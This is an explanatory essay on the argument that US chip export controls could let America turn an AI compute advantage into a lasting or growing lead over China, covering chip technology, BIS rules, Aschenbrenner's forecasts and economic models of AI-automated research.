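# The compounding-lead argument for US chip export controls on China

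## Chips, export controls and what a compounding lead means

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and of the machines that make them. The government's stated reasons were military. From 2024 onwards AI developers, think tanks and some officials added the compounding-lead argument, which holds that AI will soon do much of the research that produces better AI, and that a country with more chips could then turn a small lead into one that grows, or at least lasts. If the argument is right, chip controls are much more valuable than the military case alone suggests.

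Estimates usually put the American lead in AI at months, not years. In most industries, a lead that short would not justify giving up a market the size of China's, since a firm that releases a product eight months late loses little more than eight months of sales. A short lead in AI could matter enough to restrict a major trade partly because chips are scarce, very hard to make and useful for nearly everything an AI developer does.

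### What AI chips do

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and building or using one consists almost entirely of multiplying large tables of numbers. General-purpose processors do this slowly, but AI chips, most of which descend from graphics processors (GPUs), do thousands of multiplications at once. Compute is the processing power these chips supply.

To train a model, developers feed it text and other data, measure its errors and adjust its parameters, repeatedly, on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Before that, they run shorter experiments to test whether changes of method help. Most changes don't, so a laboratory that can do more runs will tend to find the useful ones sooner. A trained model also uses compute every time it answers somebody, which is called inference. The compounding-lead argument relies heavily on inference, because an AI system that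 does research is a running model, so the number of such systems a country can put to work depends on its chips.

A chip's performance on AI depends on its memory as well as on how fast it multiplies. A model's parameters sit in memory, and the processor has to read them again to produce each word, which can leave a fast processor waiting. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by stacking memory chips on top of one another beside the processor. Nvidia's H100 (2022) and H200 (2024) contain the same processor, but IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that the H200 has six stacks of newer HBM while the H100 has five older ones, and that this makes the H200 better at running models.

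The link between chips, called the interconnect, matters most in training. Training a large model on one chip would take far too long, so developers split the work across many chips, which must constantly exchange results and sit idle when the link is slow. NVIDIA built a switching system for the H100 that joins up to 256 chips as one unit and moves 57.6 terabytes a second among them. SIA (2025), the trade association of American chipmakers, counts memory and networking alongside processors as the backbone of AI. US export rules have also had to account for memory and networking, somewhat late.

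### Who makes them

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* describes how a TSMC process called CoWoS then mounts the processor and its memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. To print the finest patterns, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells.

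This spread of suppliers lets the United States intervene at several points, but also makes it dependent on other governments. If it blocked chips but not chipmaking tools, China could buy the tools and make its own chips. According to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, the United States has therefore worked with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022 to restrict chipmaking equipment too.

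People who favour strict controls disagree about which part of China's AI chip supply chain is weakest. FDD Action, an advocacy group that wants tighter rules, argues in *Secure Line Readout* (2026) that HBM, packaging and the processors themselves will decide whether China closes the gap. It says Washington has little direct leverage over HBM and packaging and should concentrate on processor manufacture. But the Congressional Research Service reported in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) that some experts regard HBM as a key chokepoint for Chinese AI chips, and that Beijing was pressing for looser controls on it. US rules have covered HBM since 2024.

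### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, writes and administers the rules. It keeps a list of controlled items, each with a code; advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item and its destination, so a chip that needs a licence for Shanghai may not need one for a company in Japan. BIS decides applications under a policy published in advance. For advanced chips bound for China, that policy has mostly been a "presumption of denial", meaning BIS refuses unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to.

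BIS can also restrict sales to particular buyers. Its Entity List names foreign companies and people whom the government considers a threat to national security or foreign policy, and sellers need licences to supply them. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, is the best-known entry. The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. BIS widened the rule in 2020 so that foreign chipmakers using American tools could no longer freely make chips for Huawei.

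Export controls that list companies by name can miss important firms, including businesses that a listed company sells. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government, and reportedly moved some research teams and design capability with it, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed licensing foreign technology. ChangXin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make its own HBM, was also unlisted as of September 2025 and could still buy American equipment.

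For chips, BIS relies mainly on a threshold for total processing performance (TPP), which can be calculated from a chip's specification. TPP is twice the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The doubling is there because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations.

Lockwood gives the H100's figures for 16-bit numbers in *peak FLOPS*. The chip has 528 units for multiplying tables of numbers, and each does 512 multiply-and-add steps, or 1,024 operations, per tick of the clock. Together they do 540,672 operations per tick. At 1.83 billion ticks a second, the H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second, and multiplying 989.4 by the bit length, 16, gives a TPP of roughly 15,830. The table in the National Law Review (2026) lists 15,832; the difference is rounding. Nvidia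 also advertises a rate twice as high, which assumes that half the values are zeros the chip can skip, but TPP doesn't include this doubling. Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. The H100 does twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers, for example, but its TPP is the same.

TPP is a measure of raw processing and nothing else. The H200, with its better memory, also scores 15,832.

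### The rules of 2022 and 2023

For years the US government had tried to keep China a couple of generations behind in chips, a "sliding scale" that moved forward as the technology did. On 16 September 2022, a few weeks before the first rule, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, told a technology conference in Washington that this was no longer enough. He said the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced processors and memory.

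Sullivan's words would make a good slogan for the compounding-lead argument, but he gave a different reason for them. He put computing, biotechnology and clean energy in a small group of "force multipliers" that speed progress in other fields, including military modernisation. His speech did not mention AI that improves AI.

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect from 7 October, BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its own citizens. The rule created the 3A090 category and required licences for the chips and for computers containing them. It restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers and tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. It also controlled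 chipmaking equipment and the work of American citizens and residents in Chinese chip plants. BIS argued that because Beijing deliberately merges civilian and military research, sellers often cannot tell what an item will be used for, so it wanted to control whole classes of goods and not only sales to known military users.

The 2022 definition covered a chip only if it combined high processing power with a fast link to other chips. Nvidia soon made the A800 and H800 for China, which fell outside the definition because their links ran at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. The H800 kept the H100's processing power. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, later used H800s for one of its models.

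BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), issued that October, dropped the link-speed test. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, and the H100 scores more than three times that. BIS also worried that buyers would simply gang together larger numbers of smaller chips: four chips of 4,000 each would slip under the threshold and roughly match one H100. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, officials probably wanted to lower the line to 1,600 but would then have caught gaming chips and discontinued models that did not concern them. So they added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. Somewhat weaker data-centre chips fell into a lower tier, in which a seller could notify BIS instead of applying.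 (When IFP puts the H100 at almost ten times the threshold, the 1,600 line is the one that fits.)

The stated purpose had moved a little closer to AI. BIS now wrote of "frontier" models, the most capable of their day, and their use in unmanned combat systems, missile guidance and cyber attacks. It extended the licence requirement to other countries from which chips might reach China, and to companies with Chinese parents wherever they operated. The rules remained unclear on renting chips in a foreign data centre, a gap BIS moved to close only in November 2026.

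Nvidia responded to the 2023 thresholds, which did not limit memory, with the H20, a chip with reduced processing power that kept its fast memory. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the H200 at more than six times the H20's processing power. That gap is a big handicap for training but a much smaller one for running models, where memory often limits speed.

One objection to the controls has persisted since the public comments on the 2022 rule, in which a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American suppliers. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that only the United States imposes and would keep them as focused as it could. But it defended acting quickly, arguing that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers six months to stockpile.

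### Ahead, lasting and growing

None of this depended on a theory of AI that builds AI. That theory rests on recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI to help make better AI, but people use the term for quite different things. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by a research firm that follows China's economy, treats RSI as a spectrum. At one end, AI developers use AI to write code and run chips more efficiently, as they have for years. At the other is full RSI, in which a model builds its successor with no human involved. Rhodium judged that full RSI was not yet possible but might be getting close.

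The same study describes two views of the path to full RSI. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and many advocates of strict controls believe the United States has limited time to use its compute advantage before full RSI arrives. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's longtime head, and others see RSI as another step in the ordinary development of AI and expect tighter controls mainly to speed up China's move towards self-reliance. For Rhodium Group, the central question is whether full RSI gives the front-runner a decisive lead or unfolds gradually.

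Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three claims as one: that the United States is ahead, that its lead will last, and that its lead will grow. Comparing models can settle whether it is ahead. Whether the lead lasts depends on the supply of chips and on how quickly the leader's discoveries spread. Whether it grows also depends on how AI feeds back into research, and there is less evidence about that.

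Simple arithmetic shows how far apart the last two claims are. The compute ratio is the compute available to American developers divided by the compute available to Chinese ones, wherever the chips are located. Suppose, for illustration, that the ratio is four, that compute on both sides grows fourfold a year, and that what a developer can build depends only on compute. China then reaches today's American level in twelve months and stays twelve months behind for as long as the ratio holds. In general, the lag in years is ln(*r*) / ln(*g*), where *r* is the ratio and *g* is the factor by which compute grows each year. This lead lasts without compounding. It also responds rather weakly to policy, since controls that doubled the ratio to eight would add only six months.

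With the ratio and the growth rate fixed, the lag grows only if the leader's better AI speeds up its research more than the follower's AI speeds up the follower's. The compounding-lead argument adds this assumption, which is why its advocates care so much about doublings that would otherwise add half a year to the lead. Both camps tend to overlook that if AI speeds up research equally everywhere, the lag in months may not change, but each month contains more progress. At double the old pace, a country twelve months behind is as far behind in what its systems can do as it would once have been at two years.

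## 2024: the first full statements of the argument

BIS justified its 2022 and 2023 rules by what the Chinese military might do with AI. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a less direct military argument in a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that AI would soon learn to do AI research and speed it up enormously, and that the leading country would then acquire weapons its rivals could not match.

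The argument starts from an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965: a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Aschenbrenner added dates and quantities and set the idea within a contest with China. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most mental work, by about 2027, and superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people, before 2030.

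### A decade of research in a year

Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that better algorithms were adding about half an order of magnitude a year, so the same chips could do roughly three times as much as the year before. A few hundred people at each leading developer were enough to sustain this pace. He asked what would happen if millions of AI systems joined them.

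He estimated that the industry would own tens of millions of GPUs by 2027. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute (a token is a short piece of text, often a word), those chips could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. They could instead run a million copies, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he concluded that such a workforce could fit ten years of algorithmic progress into one year or less. He put that gain at five orders of magnitude and compared it to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI's models of 2019 and 2023.

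Aschenbrenner assumed that a millionfold increase in research effort would speed up progress only tenfold, because researchers also need compute for experiments, and automated researchers would have no more of it than human ones. He called this the most important bottleneck. But he argued that automated researchers would waste less compute, since they could check code exhaustively before running it, skip experiments whose results they could predict, and test many ideas at small scale. Colleagues at AI laboratories agreed that avoiding bugs and pointless runs could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Their estimate was informed, but nobody had measured the savings.

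He also accepted that partial automation would speed up research less than one might expect. If AI did 70% of a researcher's job instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would go only about 3.3 times faster. He thought this would delay the tenfold speed-up by a couple of years, but that it would still arrive by 2028.

Another objection is that ideas get harder to find, so a far larger workforce might only keep progress at its present rate. Aschenbrenner replied that the workforce would grow far more than the historical trend had required, and that it would be a bizarre coincidence if the two effects cancelled exactly. This is a good reply to the claim that progress would not speed up, but a weaker one to someone who thinks experiments limit the pace of progress, since extra researchers would then add little however many there were.

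The counterargument Aschenbrenner found perhaps the most compelling came from a friend, James Bradbury, who pointed out that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the leading laboratories. One possible explanation is that they lack compute, which would count heavily against Aschenbrenner's argument. Another is that they lack the latest methods because, as Aschenbrenner observed, the leading developers had stopped publishing their advances. Automated researchers inside those companies would have access to those methods.

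### What a lead of months would be worth

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China, Aschenbrenner compared the military advantage from superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He argued that with billions of automated scientists working on weapons, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could create an equally large technological gap.

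He made the shorter figure conditional on a rapid intelligence explosion. In that case, he wrote, it was "plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months might separate human-level systems from much better ones. If research moved at ten times its old pace, a steady two-month lag would represent as much progress as a twenty-month lag had before.

Aschenbrenner thought that a country a few months behind might never catch up, mainly because the leader could use its head start to build missile defences or swarms of drones. After that, the follower's progress in AI would no longer threaten the leader. He also thought the leader might be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, including those on submarines.

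The Gulf War comparison is incomplete because the coalition had spent decades building and fielding its weapons, whereas a country a few months ahead in AI would at first have mainly designs. Aschenbrenner answered that robot factories would eventually make production very fast, and that hacking might disable an enemy's forces before the leader had to build much. A lead of months may not leave enough time for the robot factories, so the case for "mere months" depends heavily on hacking and other attacks that need little hardware. He acknowledged that unknown limits of science and practical frictions could slow all of this down.

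He also wanted the lead for safety, because developers might need to stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make sure they could control their systems, or devote much of their compute to that problem. With a two-year lead they could do either, but with a two-month lead they would keep racing for fear of China. The argument works only if the leader is willing to give up some of its lead to be cautious, and competition among American companies could use up the same margin.

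### Secrets ahead of chips

Aschenbrenner praised chip controls as "an incredibly prescient move at the time", but in *Lock Down the Labs*, his chapter on security, he ranked them well below secrecy. He guessed that the controls made compute about three times as expensive for Chinese developers. He thought American algorithmic secrets would be worth a cluster 10 to 100 times larger if the laboratories could keep them.

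By his trend estimates, chips and algorithms together increased AI's effective compute about tenfold a year. At that rate, if a threefold cost left China with a third of the compute, the higher cost would be worth about six months of lead, while the secrets would be worth one to two years.

He also thought China could make adequate chips. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had a 7-nanometre process, the same class Nvidia used for its A100. Huawei's Ascend 910B, made on that process, sold for about $17,000 and performed much like an A100. An H100 was perhaps three times better and cost $20,000 to $25,000, so Chinese buyers paid two to three times as much for the same performance.

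Even a large rise in manufacturing cost would not have worried him much, because Nvidia's margins are so high. He put the cost of making a GPU, with its memory and packaging, at under 20% of the price, and GPUs at 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre. If a Chinese factory spent three times as much per chip and added only the extra cost to the price, the chip would cost at most 40% more, and the data centre about a quarter more. At ten times the manufacturing cost, the data centre would cost roughly twice as much, which a determined government could pay.

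This calculation is about price, but export controls can also work by limiting quantity. If SMIC cannot make enough working chips, buyers cannot solve the problem by paying more. Aschenbrenner called the volume of Chinese 7-nanometre production a critical open question, though he thought there was a reasonable chance of large-scale output within a few years. He also noted that Huawei was still using Western HBM and wondered why US rules did not yet cover it.

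He thought electricity would limit the largest clusters more than chips would, and that China had the advantage in electricity. In a decade, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. He urged Americans to use their natural gas and relax permitting. He also wanted the big clusters built in the United States or close democratic allies rather than in Gulf states, whose governments might seize them or give China access.

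Aschenbrenner made his heaviest demands of the AI companies. He wanted data centres with no outside network connection, security clearances for research staff, work inside secure government-style rooms and regular test attacks by the National Security Agency. He warned that otherwise China would obtain key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. He worried most about the theft of a finished automated researcher. China could copy it, start its own intelligence explosion and immediately wipe out the American lead. If it took fewer precautions, it might even finish before the United States.

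RAND later studied the same problem and found algorithmic insights far harder to protect than a model's parameters, because the insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. That makes Aschenbrenner's preferred measure hard to carry out, and may explain why chips became the centre of the compounding-lead argument even though he ranked them second. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a review on a personal website, points out that governments could control nuclear weapons because they could control uranium and plutonium, while anyone who obtains a model can copy it without limit. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI, because they are physical objects, few firms can make them, and customs officers can stop them at a border.

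Aschenbrenner's account of research gives a further reason. If compute for experiments is the main bottleneck once AI does the research, and chips also determine how many automated researchers a country can run, then a chip shortage slows research in two ways. He supplied these premises in his chapter on the intelligence explosion, but in his chapter on China he treated compute as an obstacle that Beijing could probably overcome by building.

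### The forecasts two years on

Sceptics in 2024 doubted that AGI could come so soon, and some looked at the background of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was predicting it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, listed his claims and then added a "reality check" that mentioned his roots in effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in catastrophic risks. His background is a reason to check his figures, many of which are specific enough to check.

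His investment forecast has been fairly accurate. He expected the world to be spending $1 trillion a year on AI by 2027, and Goldman Sachs projected about that much for 2026, including $581 billion in the United States. He was too optimistic about revenue. He extended the trend of the time and predicted that one of the technology giants would reach $100 billion a year from AI in mid-2026. Specialist AI developers are only roughly comparable, but You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to a little over $40 billion in August 2026. At that pace it would pass $100 billion around the middle of 2027, about a year after his date. Anthropic's revenue was growing faster, from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than threefold in the first quarter of 2026.

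These figures show that he was right about how much money AI would attract. They are much weaker evidence that automated research can compress a decade of progress into a year, which the rest of his argument depends on. He said AI could match the best human researchers by the end of 2027, and dated the speed-up to 2028.

Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have fared worse than his technical ones. In the chapter *The Project* he predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence, lead a coalition of democracies and impose a nonproliferation regime on everyone else. Dubach reviewed the record up to May 2026 and judged most of the technical forecasts right or on course, but found that the laboratories had not merged, the coalition had not formed and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars. The US government had also loosened its chip controls and approved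 exports to large data centres in the Gulf. Aschenbrenner had expected governments that saw rapid progress to respond as they would in wartime, but the US government had so far mostly treated AI as a business.

### Whether declaring a race starts one

The essay's claim that the first country to build superintelligence can disarm all the others might cause the race the essay warns of. Chinese officials can read it too, and if they believe it, they have reason to spend more, steal more and, in the worst case, attack American data centres before the United States builds superintelligence.

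Aschenbrenner agreed that the incentives would be dangerous, writing that the pressure to strike first would be "tremendous" and that a close race was the most likely route to catastrophe. But he argued that China would recognize AI's importance anyway as models improved and company values rose sharply, so American restraint would not prevent a race and might cause the United States to lose it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" argued that an early treaty would fail. Arms control worked in the 1980s partly because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so a country gained little by cheating and building a few more. If a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a secret crash programme could give one side that lead, and each side would expect the other to try one. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to establish clear superiority first and negotiate once China could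 see that it would lose. The United States would then offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and stay out of China's internal affairs if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. The same year, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that an "entente" of democracies offer a similar bargain.

The difficulty is the period before that offer, when a government about to lose permanently has the strongest motive to sabotage its rival. Aschenbrenner hoped the offer would come early enough to remove that motive. China would also have to trust a country with overwhelming power to keep its promises.

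Talk of a race continued in the United States. In January 2025 a memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project, *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition*, called for "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. It is less clear whether China has joined the race. *How did Leo do?* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used Anthropic's model Claude to help collect evidence on the essay's predictions, and its readers disagreed about China. One saw no arms race, only Chinese developers distilling other companies' models. Another thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024 but found little sign of a state-backed push for scale, and noted that Beijing was discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips to help Huawei. They could not settle much about the predicted theft of secrets, since successful espionage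 might not have come to light.

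## How more chips could become a lasting lead, step by step

Aschenbrenner had most of the pieces of the compounding-lead argument in 2024, but he ranked American secrets above American chips. To put chips first, an advocate of export controls has to show that five things are true at once:

1. AI can do most of the work of AI research. That work divides roughly into engineering, which means writing and running the code for experiments, and what IFP calls "research taste", which means deciding which experiments are worth trying. If people still have to do a large share of either, they set the pace, and extra chips buy little more than they do now.
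2. Compute sets how many AI researchers a country can run and how many experiments they can make. If a few thousand AI researchers could do the whole job, or if good ideas rarely needed testing, a country with a sixth of the chips would lose little.
3. Better software feeds back into both. An improvement that halves the cost of running a model lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and may make their experiments cheaper too. Where this feedback is weak, the country with more chips still leads, but its lead stops growing.
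4. Spillovers do not carry the gains to the rival. If Chinese developers learn of each advance through papers, hiring, distillation or theft, they get the benefit of research they lacked the chips to do, and the lead shrinks to the time it takes news to travel.
5. Export controls keep the compute ratio high while all this goes on. If China makes enough chips, smuggles them or rents them abroad, the ratio falls before the lead has had time to build.

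The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a policy version of this reasoning in July 2025. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) wrote that a country with more compute can train better models, run more copies of them and do more experiments, and that these advantages "are likely to generate a self-reinforcing cycle of AI development". Before releasing their newest models, leading companies use them to design experiments, write training data and tune the next generation. This cycle is milder than an intelligence explosion because it doesn't require AI to do most of the research. Egan expected the gap between the United States and China to widen if technical trends held and controls hurt China more over time.

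Egan also conceded that rivals can copy algorithms and data quickly. Better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given capability about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a sixth of the leader's compute could match any American model about 21 months later without buying another chip, provided it learned the better methods. She answered that leadership depends on having the newest capabilities and running many copies of the models, both of which take chips.

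### A model with two countries

Having six times as many chips is a big advantage only if a huge AI workforce can do things that a large one cannot. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), 22 authors including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. Models use around 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to a working day. OpenAI's chips could therefore run about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's. A rival with a sixth of that compute could still run more than 3 million.

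Economists have an equation for how research effort turns into progress, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of AI work a developer gets out of a given amount of compute, C. Once AI does the research, research effort is C times S, because a country can run more AI researchers either by adding chips or by making each researcher cheaper to run. Software efficiency then grows at the rate

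k · C^λ · S^(λ−β)

where k is a constant. The return to research effort is λ (lambda): at λ = 0.5, four times the effort doubles the pace. The rate at which ideas get harder to find as software improves is β (beta).

The numbers that follow are illustrative. The compute ratio is 6, in line with forecasts from late 2026, and λ is 0.5. Both countries start with the same software and neither adds chips. China then takes √6, or about 2.45, times as long as the United States to reach any given level of software, whatever the value of β. The size of the software gap this delay produces depends on β.

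With β = 0.5, the two exponents on S cancel. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find but also adds enough AI researchers to find it just as fast. If China doubles its software efficiency once a year, the United States doubles its own 2.45 times a year. After two years, the United States has made 4.9 doublings and China has made two, so the United States is about 7.5 times ahead, and the gap keeps widening.

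With β = 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. Progress slows in both countries, but more in the United States, which is further along. The ratio between their software levels settles near 6, the same as the compute ratio. If both countries also increased their compute fourfold a year, software would eventually improve fourfold a year too, and the US lead would hold steady at about fifteen months.

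If some American gains spill over to China, they close part of the gap each year. Call the rate δ (delta), and measure the gap in doublings. In the β = 0.5 case, faster American research adds 1.45 doublings a year to the gap, while spillovers subtract δ times its size. The gap stops growing when the two balance, at (2.45 − 1)/δ doublings. With δ = 1, that is 1.45 doublings, which leaves the United States permanently 2.7 times ahead. Halving China's compute would slow Chinese research to 0.71 doublings a year but raise the gap only to 1.74 doublings.

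Starting from δ = 1 and changing one thing at a time gives these results:

| Change | Final gap, in doublings | China's lag, in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.45 | 7 |
| China's compute halved | 1.74 | 8.5 |
| American compute doubled | 2.46 | 8.5 |
| Spillover rate halved | 2.90 | 14 |

Halving China's chips and doubling America's have the same effect on the lag, because the lag depends only on the compute ratio. But the American build-out widens the gap much more when the gap is measured in doublings. Even a complete cut-off, which would end China's own research and put the lag at twelve months, would only just match the build-out, with a gap of 2.45 doublings. No compute ratio can push the lag past 1/δ years. Slowing the spillovers raises that limit, which supports Aschenbrenner's ranking of secrets over chips.

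Advocates of chip controls have two good replies. The first is that absorbing spillovers also takes compute. A Chinese developer needs chips to test a borrowed idea, train on another company's outputs and run the resulting model, so controls may lower δ as well as slow Chinese research. The second is that δ describes how fast people and papers move, which AI may not speed up. If AI made research ten times faster in both countries while ideas leaked at the old pace, China would still be seven months behind, but those seven months would contain 14.5 doublings instead of 1.45.

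### How fast ideas get harder to find

Which of the two values of β is closer to the truth is an open empirical question. Researchers usually put it in terms of λ/β, the returns to research effort, which they call r. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, explain r with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of its software, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half, and progress keeps slowing. If the next doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and every later doubling comes sooner. Progress speeds up when each doubling takes less than twice the work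 of the one before it, which is the case when r is above 1.

In the two-country model, r is exactly 1 when β = 0.5 and falls to 0.5 when β = 1. If r were above 1, the American lead would grow faster and faster until something else stopped it.

Researchers estimate r from how many times software efficiency doubled for each doubling of research effort. Eth and Davidson collected estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI: 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After adjusting upward for improvements that these measures miss, such as better tools around a trained model, they guessed that r was between 1 and 4. They cut that guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a case in which the supply of chips stops growing, which never happened in the years the data cover. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation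 would affect the economy, uses a value of 1.25 for software.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), from Epoch AI, is the most careful attempt and the one that its own authors trust least. It uses the number of published papers as a measure of research effort, and its central estimates for the three fields studied are between 1.2 and 1.9. The whole 90% range is above 1 only for language models. But a count of papers on language misses ideas that came from other fields. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections" that owe a lot to work on images.

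So they tried a measure based on OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers, which gives an estimate just under 1. This measure has the opposite flaw, because it leaves out academic research that OpenAI drew on. They then raised a more basic problem. About two thirds of a laboratory's research money goes to compute, so under a common assumption about how the inputs combine, adding researchers without adding compute is worth only a third as much as adding both. Dividing by three puts all of their estimates below 1.

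Chan and colleagues used the same data a year later and projected faster acceleration. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. They calculate that if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed progress, including shortages of compute and data, each doubling of software efficiency would take 76% as long as the last, and progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. They warn that compute grew rapidly over the period the data covers, so some gains credited to researchers may have come from more chips. But they also note that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including these would raise r.

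These estimates are less independent than they look. Davidson also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, Whitfill has worked on several of the main studies, and most of the numbers are based on Epoch AI's data. Their agreement that r is probably around 1 or 2 is therefore weaker evidence than if separate teams had reached it.

The debate over r, the ratio λ/β, is about whether AI progress explodes, but how much a compute advantage is worth depends on λ alone. *GATE* uses a λ of 0.4, at which six times the compute makes research about twice as fast. At Chan and colleagues' average of 1.40, it makes research twelve times as fast, and the United States would do in 17 months what took China 17 years. Yet *GATE* and Chan and colleagues have similar values of r. A λ above 1 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, when in practice they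 duplicate some of each other's work. But *GATE* also acknowledges that the data give a better estimate of the ratio than of λ or β separately, so the case for chip controls depends on a poorly estimated number.

### Whether AI researchers can do without experiments

The argument so far treats research effort as a single input. In practice, research combines thinking, which AI may soon supply in large quantities, with experiments, which need chips however clever the researcher is. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, a laboratory can make up for a shortage of experiments with more thinking, but if it is below 1, it eventually can't, and progress stalls for lack of compute.

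Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the firms used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu took this as a sign that compute and researchers are good substitutes, and put the elasticity at 2.58.

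They then accounted for the growth of the largest models, which makes a test near the size of the newest model more expensive each year even as each unit of compute gets cheaper. This lowered the estimated elasticity to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same data therefore led to opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers were assumed to need compute or full-scale experiments.

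Neither answer is secure. The study has only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They instead applied one ratio to every firm in every year, taken from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. That assumption determines the number of full-scale experiments each firm could run in their data, and they admit that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. They do establish, within their model, that if the elasticity is below 1, AI can set off an explosion through software alone only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers would already have set one off.

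In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson worked out that a low elasticity would limit the speed of research if the supply of chips stayed fixed, however many AI researchers joined and however clever they were. Epoch AI had pointed to an elasticity of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research had the same elasticity, and thinking and experiments mattered equally, the limit would be about six times today's pace. Estimates from other parts of the economy imply limits between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

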